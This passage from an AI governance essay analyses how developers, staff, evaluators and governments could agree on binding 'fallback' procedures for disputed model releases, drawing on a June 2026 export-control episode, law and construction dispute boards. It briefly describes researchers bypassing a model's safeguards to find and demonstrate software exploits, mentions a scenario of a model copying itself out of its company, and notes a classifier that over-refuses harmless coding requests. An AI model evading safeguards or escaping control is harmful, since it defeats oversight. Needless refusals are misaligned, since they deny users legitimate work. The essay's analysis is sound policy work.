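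OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers on 9 October 2026 shows how uncertain such protection can feel. The company accused Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni of a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on handling sensitive information, according to the Associated Press. It said the dismissals were not about safety concerns or speaking out. The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, the outside evaluator. He said talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement.

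Outsiders do not have the evidence to decide between these accounts. A company needs to protect secrets, and a safety researcher can mishandle them. But whoever is right, cautious employees will say less if they cannot tell which contact with an evaluator is legitimate and which is misconduct. A fallback could reduce this uncertainty by naming the evaluators staff may speak to, listing the material they may share, and requiring someone outside their chain of command to approve any discipline that follows.

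### Publication

Publishing a rule lets outsiders notice when a company breaks it. For example, a blogger argued that Anthropic had failed to publish a discussion of Mythos's risks that its published rules required. About once a year, Anthropic also commissions an outside review of whether it followed its policy's main procedures, but the review does not cover whether the company's decisions were good.

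Companies sometimes disclose their own breaches. After the policy's first year, Anthropic reported that it had completed one set of evaluations three days late, that some evaluations had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and that tests in one area had not been designed to provide the promised safety margin. It judged that none of this had added much risk. Few companies admit such small failures, and doing so makes Anthropic's other reports somewhat more believable. But it responded partly by loosening the rule, extending the interval between evaluations from three months to six because the shorter interval had encouraged rushed work.

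Publication works best against a breach that a company wants to hide. It did not stop Anthropic from removing its pause commitment, which the company did openly and with a long explanation. Anthropic must publish a new version of its policy no later than the day it takes effect, so it can change the policy without warning. A fallback would be more credible if any weakening took effect only after, say, 90 days and never applied to a model already in dispute. Executives could still weaken the policy, but not to release a disputed model.

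### What the law compels

The law can give frontier developers more reason to keep a promise. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect in January 2027. The European Union's AI Act is also binding, and developers can voluntarily follow its code of practice to show that they comply with the Act.

| | California | New York | European Union |
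|---|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Assess and reduce systemic risks; signatories of the code proceed only if they find the risks acceptable |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
| Power to stop a release over its risks | None | None | The European Commission can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
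| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Neither American law requires a developer to pause, but California's could still support a fallback because it makes a developer's published framework legally binding. If a company wrote a complete fallback into that framework and then ignored it, the state attorney general could seek a fine. The law also protects employees responsible for assessing or managing severe risks if they report a substantial danger to the authorities, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal reporting channel.

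A developer can easily get around this by amending the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days, or by keeping its more ambitious promises in another document. Anthropic meets the legal requirements partly through a separate Frontier Compliance Framework and describes the *Responsible Scaling Policy* as voluntary. A fallback that appeared only in the voluntary document might have no legal force under the statute. Parties who want legal backing should therefore insist that the fallback be in the document the law covers.

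The American fines are also small. California's strictest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, or about $1.4 million a day. Even the smallest of them could pay the maximum fine for one violation with less than a day's revenue. The European maximum of 3% equals about eleven days' revenue, which a company would find much harder to treat as a routine business expense.

Europe's code comes closest to requiring a pause. A signatory promises not to develop, sell or use a model unless it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. But the developer both defines "acceptable" and judges whether the risks meet that definition, so the code does not settle a dispute between the developer's executives and its safety staff. The Commission's power to restrict or recall a model backs a pause more strongly, because it comes from the AI Act and also applies to developers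 that never signed the code.

### Letting governments block releases

In November, Amodei proposed going further with a law to block models whose safety has not kept up with their capabilities. In its policy, Anthropic similarly recommends that third parties decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are good enough, probably through national regulation.

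A law of this kind would address two weaknesses of voluntary promises. The company could not release itself from the rule when it became expensive to follow, and domestic competitors would have to obey the same rule. Foreign competitors would not, unless their own governments agreed to a similar rule.

California came close to such a law in 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047. The bill would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor vetoed it. Anthropic had asked legislators to narrow the state's power to act before any harm occurred. New York's legislature put a similar ban in the original RAISE Act, but later amendments removed it. Amodei's support for a power to block releases is therefore a considerable change, and people who want such a law should welcome it. But his position requires little sacrifice until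 a bill exists and Anthropic has a model that the bill would stop.

Governments have a time-inconsistency problem too. A regulator may promise to judge models on safety alone, then approve a risky one because the country is falling behind or block a safe one because its maker has offended the president. Giving the job to an independent agency with published criteria and a right of appeal would help. A regulator may also lack the staff to judge a frontier model quickly, and only money and recruitment would help with that.

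Existing US law offers two ways to assign the burden of proof. A drug company cannot sell a new medicine until the Food and Drug Administration approves it. Companies planning a large merger must notify the government and usually wait 30 days, after which they can go ahead unless officials ask for more information or go to court. Applied to AI, the drug rule would give more protection against a catastrophe, but a slow regulator could hold up every new system. A deadline like the one for mergers would protect developers from endless delay, though a dangerous system could be deployed if officials missed it.

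A narrower power might be enough for fallbacks. The law could let a court order a developer to carry out a fallback it had already filed with a regulator. The judge would have to decide only whether the trigger had occurred and whether the company had met the exit condition, not whether the model was safe. In the invented example, the judge would count the committee's votes and check whether the outside team had spent 200 hours trying to get past the safeguards.

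## When the parties accept a fallback

A court can enforce a fallback only if somebody has agreed to one. A party accepts a fallback if it consents to the rule and abides by it when the result is unfavorable. A developer that signs an agreement and later looks for loopholes hasn't accepted the fallback in this sense.

Five conditions would probably make acceptance more likely:

- every party prefers the fallback to the disagreement point, by its own estimates
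- the parties agree on it before anyone knows whose system is at issue
- the agreement fixes how long it lasts and what ends it
- neither side picks the judge alone
- rivals carry a similar burden

Nobody appears to have tested these conditions together. The first comes from bargaining theory, and the other four rest on argument and a few cases.

### Arguments for and against the conditions

As the worked example showed, a party has no reason to sign a rule that leaves it worse off than having no rule. But it may accept a poor fallback because its alternative is even worse. OpenAI may have been in that position when it agreed to limit GPT-5.6, two weeks after the government forced Anthropic to withdraw its newest models. A party that signs under that kind of pressure may back out once the pressure eases.

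People choose fairer rules when they don't know which side they will be on, which is a reason to agree on a fallback early. Suppose five developers consider a rule that would leave the developer whose system is in dispute 50 units worse off and each of the others 15 units better off, because it protects them from a dangerous system. If each is equally likely to be next, the rule has an expected value of 0.2 × (−50) + 0.8 × 15 = +2 for each developer, so all five would sign. Once everyone knows whose system is in dispute, that developer would refuse because the rule would leave it 50 units worse off.

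In practice, developers are not equally likely to cause the next dispute. The leader can often guess that its own system will cause the first one, and if it puts the chance at 60%, the rule is worth −24 to it. Any developer that puts its own chance above about 23% would refuse the rule. The leader would more easily accept a rule that covers several years, because another developer may take the lead in that time. Early rules also go out of date, as Anthropic found when its models reached the top of its autonomy tests. The parties could settle early who decides a dispute and what happens in the meantime, and choose the technical test later.

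A fixed length and exit condition let a developer work out the most it could lose from a fallback, and let objectors see what they would gain. During the hold, however, people may discover a new danger that the exit test doesn't cover. The agreement could allow one extension for this, provided the judge, not the objectors, decides that the danger is new.

If one side picks the judge, the other will expect to lose and will start looking for ways to avoid the decision before it is made. Two sides choosing together, though, may settle on someone neither minds instead of the person who knows most. A jointly chosen judge is also hard to impose on governments, which rarely let an outsider overrule them on national security and may have secret evidence they won't share.

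Developers most often raise the last condition, and the worked example partly supports them because a rival's release made an independent evaluation far less valuable to the evaluator. But if everyone waits until all rivals agree, the most reckless company can block any agreement. Asking rivals to follow the same rule would be more sensible than asking them to accept the same delay. A company whose system passes the test would then not have to wait, even if a competitor had to wait 45 days.

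### The export controls of June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of a single model. It released Fable 5, which had strong safeguards, to the public, and Mythos 5, which had fewer, only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. On 12 June the government ordered Anthropic to cut off access for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. The order relied on export controls, which can treat giving a foreigner access to a technology as an export even inside the United States. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic couldn't reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

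The argument was about Fable 5's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had bypassed them and used the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model the company tried could write the same demonstration. If so, the bypass gave attackers nothing new. But Anthropic ran those tests itself, and the government has not published its side of the case.

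On 26 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, allowed Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", in a letter that Fortune (2026) described. Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but it also refuses harmless coding requests more often. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access resumed the next day. In return, DW reports, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on protocols for future models, and report malicious activity. The Commerce Department may reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic breaks these commitments or if "circumstances change".

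| Condition | June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Each party prefers it to the disagreement point | Anthropic had no choice; it obeyed the order and objected publicly |
| Agreed before anyone knew whose system | No |
| Fixed length and exit condition | Neither, as far as anyone has disclosed |
| Neither side picks the judge alone | The government raised the concern, imposed the controls and decided when to lift them |
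| Rivals carry a similar burden | Not at first, though OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 two weeks later |

Anthropic complied with the order but did not accept it. The company wrote that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially halt all new releases. It also repeated that it wants the government to have the power to block unsafe deployments through a process set out in statute.

The government had begun to build a process ten days before it acted, when President Trump's executive order of 2 June called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. Under section 3(c), the order does not authorise any mandatory licensing. NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* points out that the same section sets up a government benchmark for when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold,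 which a mandatory scheme would also need. A shared benchmark would be useful for fallbacks too, because it could serve as a trigger that neither side wrote for the dispute at hand.

The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is voluntary in name only, because developers have seen what happened to Anthropic. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had reached a similar conclusion in June. Saif Khan, a technology adviser under President Biden, called the approvals "almost vibes-based", according to PYMNTS. These critics are probably right that developers feel pressure to join. When a developer joins a programme after watching a competitor lose its two best models overnight, an outsider can't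 tell whether it wants to help or is afraid.

### What an agreed procedure would have changed

Suppose the government and the leading developers had agreed in May on what to do about a newly discovered jailbreak. The developer would have 24 hours to block the affected requests or send them to a weaker model. A technical team that both sides had chosen would then have ten days to judge how much the jailbreak added to what attackers could already do.

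If the parties had accepted a fallback, Anthropic could have kept Fable 5 running for ordinary work. By its own account, the company had released the model to hundreds of millions of people. They lost access for 19 days because of a cybersecurity problem unrelated to most of their work. The eventual fix was narrow, since Fable 5 now passes blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. A fallback procedure would also have required the government to explain its concern to someone, even if the explanation stayed secret.

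The procedure might not have made the repair any faster. The new classifier took about two weeks, and officials could have insisted on it whatever the technical team found. A good argument for letting a government act first is that 24 hours could have been too long if Amazon had found a universal jailbreak, which unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. The procedure could permit an immediate shutdown in that case and require the government to give reasons within three days. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to create a similar temporary power to restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure, review by the courts and perhaps a congressional override.

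The harder problem is that the two sides had no common measure of how bad a jailbreak was. Anthropic acknowledged after the dispute that governments have "no agreed-upon standard for when to act", and began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft scores a jailbreak on four criteria:

- how far it takes the user beyond existing tools
- how many different kinds of attack it helps with
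- how little work it takes to turn into an attack
- how easily someone can find or obtain it

By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score low on the first two. But Anthropic also described it as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws, which sounds easy to do and to discover, so it might score high on the others. Two honest people could still disagree about the total unless they had agreed on the weights beforehand. And if developers draft the scale and apply it to their own products, one side would still choose the judge. Anthropic has made a start by inviting governments and outside researchers to criticise the draft.

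### Construction dispute boards

Builders face a related problem. On a large project, the owner and the contractor may disagree about who should pay for unexpected rock in a tunnel, and neither can afford to stop work for a two-year lawsuit. Many contracts therefore set up a board of one or three experts at the start of the project, a practice that dates from the 1970s, when an early board served on Colorado's Eisenhower Tunnel. The members visit the site and read the progress reports, so they already know the work when a dispute arises.

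American boards usually give recommendations, but under the 2017 standard contracts of FIDIC, an international federation of consulting engineers, both sides must comply with the board's decision at once. The board normally has 84 days to decide. A side that objects has 28 days to give notice and may later take the dispute to arbitration, but it must obey the decision in the meantime. If neither side objects in time, the decision becomes final. The two sides share the board's fees equally.

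This arrangement meets four of the five conditions. The parties agree to it before any dispute, both help choose the members, the deadlines are fixed, and each side usually prefers it to years of litigation. The fifth condition, which concerns rivals, hardly matters here because nobody else is building the same tunnel.

The Dispute Resolution Board Foundation, which promotes these boards, has long reported that about 98% of the disputes the boards hear go no further. That is impressive even if somewhat exaggerated, but the figure comes largely from projects whose owners wanted a board and were willing to report the results, and some of the disputes would have ended anyway. Some losers probably still thought the board was wrong and gave up because arbitration was expensive. That is good enough for a fallback, because parties can accept a result by abiding by it even if they still disagree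 with it.

The comparison with AI fails in an important way because construction disputes are mostly about money and time. An arbitrator who overturns a decision two years later can order one side to repay the other with interest, but nobody can repay the victims of a catastrophe. Making decisions binding until overturned therefore suits an order to hold a system back much better than permission to release it. A board for AI could make its holds take effect immediately, but give objectors ten days to appeal before a release.

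Speed is another difficulty. Eighty-four days is quick for a dispute over a bridge, but OpenAI released Astra 28 days after finding that it could not rule out critical capabilities. Construction boards can also draw on a detailed contract and generations of engineering practice, while a board for AI would have no established standard for judging whether safeguards were adequate. A mistake about an AI system's safety could also harm people outside the dispute, which a mistake over a contractor's payment seldom does.

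### What rivals have agreed so far

No leading developer wants to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares their position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players would both gain by cooperating, but each does better by defecting whatever the other does. Altman nevertheless said on a podcast after the Hugging Face break-in that developers may have to pace AI to give society time to "harden" against its new abilities.

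The "Pacing the Frontier" letter of 28 July is the broadest sign that people inside the companies would accept a common rule. Its signatories include Amodei, Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI said in a statement, which appears in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, that the world will need to slow AI "at some point in the future" if development accelerates enough.

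The letter's main strength is its timing, because the signatories asked for a way to slow down before they knew whose model would require it. But they did not specify what would trigger a slowdown, how long it would last or who would judge, and people would disagree about those points. The signatories' leaders already disagree about who should judge. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei wants a federal agency that can block a release, modelled on the one that regulates aviation. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind prefers a standards body that the industry funds and the government oversees, as in the American securities business. Altman favours an international forum led by the United States and modelled on the nuclear inspectorate.

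Shared capability thresholds would be a smaller step. In September Altman welcomed the idea of a "federal framework that sets consistent safety requirements", and the government's planned benchmark could supply the measurements. Each company now writes its own thresholds, so OpenAI's finding about Astra in August did not oblige Anthropic to do anything. Under a common threshold, the same test result would require the same safeguards or delay from any developer. Developers would also be less tempted to adjust a definition just before a model meets it. However, competitors who have to agree on a threshold may choose one that none of them expects to reach soon.

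On 29 September, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI) signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's preferred term for AI. Each company promised internal controls on its models, a team to check those controls, an independent outside auditor, and a committee of independent directors to oversee the results. AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding". Mondaq's *Trump’s AI Accord* notes that it includes no penalties, names no auditors and assigns no agency to supervise it.

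The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's task force. They agreed to hire their auditors and form their internal teams by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also "aim" to have the board committees meet by the end of January. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

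The accord is evidence that fierce competitors will sign the same promise, but this one required little of them. AP observes that the companies were already taking some of the steps. Each company can choose its own auditor, and the accord doesn't provide for a pause if the auditor finds that the controls have failed. Adding one sentence could make it a fallback, such as a promise to delay a model's release for 45 days if the auditor and the company disagree about whether its controls work. The companies' reaction to that sentence would be much better evidence of what they accept than their signatures on the current text.

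### Exchanging if-then plans

*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) proposes a way for people who can't agree on the probability of a disaster to still tell each other what they would do if one seemed close. A public authority would publish scenarios, such as one in which a model copies itself out of a company but fails to improve itself. Developers, cloud providers, government agencies, and operators of power grids and similar systems would each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority would then look for gaps and conflicts between the plans.

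Mengesha cites laboratory games about climate change in which players could avert a catastrophe by contributing enough money to a common fund. When players did not know how much was enough, cooperation collapsed, even among people who wanted to cooperate. Mengesha attributes this to doubt about what others would do, and published plans could reduce that doubt. To discourage empty promises, participants could post bonds that they would lose if they failed to act. Those with good plans could get public computing power or government contracts.

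The proposal would have been useful in June because agencies would also have had to file plans. If the Commerce Department had stated in advance how it would respond to a reported jailbreak, Anthropic could have objected before the plan affected hundreds of millions of users. But filing a plan only announces it, and the other parties may strongly oppose it. Mengesha also expects companies to resist, since vagueness gives them bargaining power with regulators and competitors, and a trigger that goes off by mistake is expensive. The suggestion that transparency may be enough without legal commitment seems optimistic, since Anthropic published a promise to pause and later withdrew it.

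### What competition law allows

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, applies to agreements. A company that decides by itself to pause has made no agreement, so it runs little risk of violating the law. A fallback between a developer and its own safety staff, or between a developer and an evaluator, should carry about as little risk, because no competitor takes part.

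Companies can often exchange information lawfully, but it depends on what they share. Courts usually weigh the benefits of an exchange against its harm to competition, an approach called the rule of reason. Several experts noted in The Indian Express's *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* that US authorities have said companies may share information about cybersecurity. A warning about a new jailbreak fits that description well. A plan that reveals when a company expects to launch its next model is riskier, because competitors could use it to slow down together without signing an agreement. Companies that file if-then plans would be wiser to send the commercial details to a public authority than to each other.

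Of the fallbacks, a joint agreement to pause carries the most legal risk. Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that it looks like an agreement between competitors to limit output, which courts ordinarily treat as illegal per se, without considering the reasons for it. Even under the rule of reason, safety may not be an adequate defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected engineers' argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public. The companies could reply that catastrophic risk to outsiders is different, but they would have to make that argument in a lawsuit with triple damages at stake.

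Commitments, inspections and penalties make a joint promise to pause more credible, but they also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement exists. A shared auditor that contracts separately with each company is easier to defend, though Felstead warns that this arrangement still lets one company's failed test restrict another's output. A law requiring the pause would largely remove the problem, because companies that pause to obey a statute are not conspiring with each other.

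On 18 September, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that their main evidence is the companies' leaders' public support for Amodei's essay on pacing on the day it appeared. The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down alone. Public agreement with an essay is weak evidence of a cartel, but the suit gives company lawyers a reason to advise silence.

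Amodei had asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for one before starting work, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Both may be right, since talking about safety tests needs much less legal protection than agreeing to stop. Miller also thinks the companies have more room for joint safety work than the argument over a waiver suggests, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*.

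Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. By October the administration was calling the request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. That suspicion is reasonable, because a pause could protect the leading companies from smaller competitors. But the White House accord commits the same companies to meet regularly and set standards, which Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) says may itself raise antitrust concerns. A written opinion from the Justice Department on one specific fallback would be more useful and easier to defend than a broad exemption.

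### People who bear the risk but have no seat

A developer and its evaluator can carry out a fallback without asking anyone else, so in practice it hardly matters whether people outside the negotiations accept it. Their acceptance matters more over time, because voters can elect governments that overturn the arrangement, and customers can sue, as the four subscribers did.

One can also object on moral grounds to two parties deciding how much risk a third should bear. Patients sign a consent form before a risky operation, but nobody has asked the residents of Lagos or Lima whether they accept a one-in-10,000 chance of catastrophe from an American company's model. The June order showed how little weight foreigners can have. It singled them out for exclusion, and the government negotiated their return without them.

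Getting everybody's consent is impossible, so requiring it would stop every release, including those that could save lives. Outsiders also disagree among themselves. The subscribers who sued wanted competition to set the pace of AI development, while many people who fear AI want development to stop. Societies usually handle such conflicts through public authorities, which decide, for example, how safe an aircraft must be. But a national authority represents only its own citizens, and the companies' customers and potential victims are all over the world.

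The administration's task force is supposed to consult consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations before it reports on AI's risks early in 2027, but being consulted gives them no power. Under a stronger version, a randomly chosen panel of citizens, from several countries if possible, would set the risk limit that a fallback must enforce. The panel wouldn't need to understand how a model is trained, since evaluators would still judge whether a particular system met the limit. The panel could also appoint one person with the right to invoke the fallback, so that a release could not go ahead simply because the developer and its usual critics had tired of arguing.
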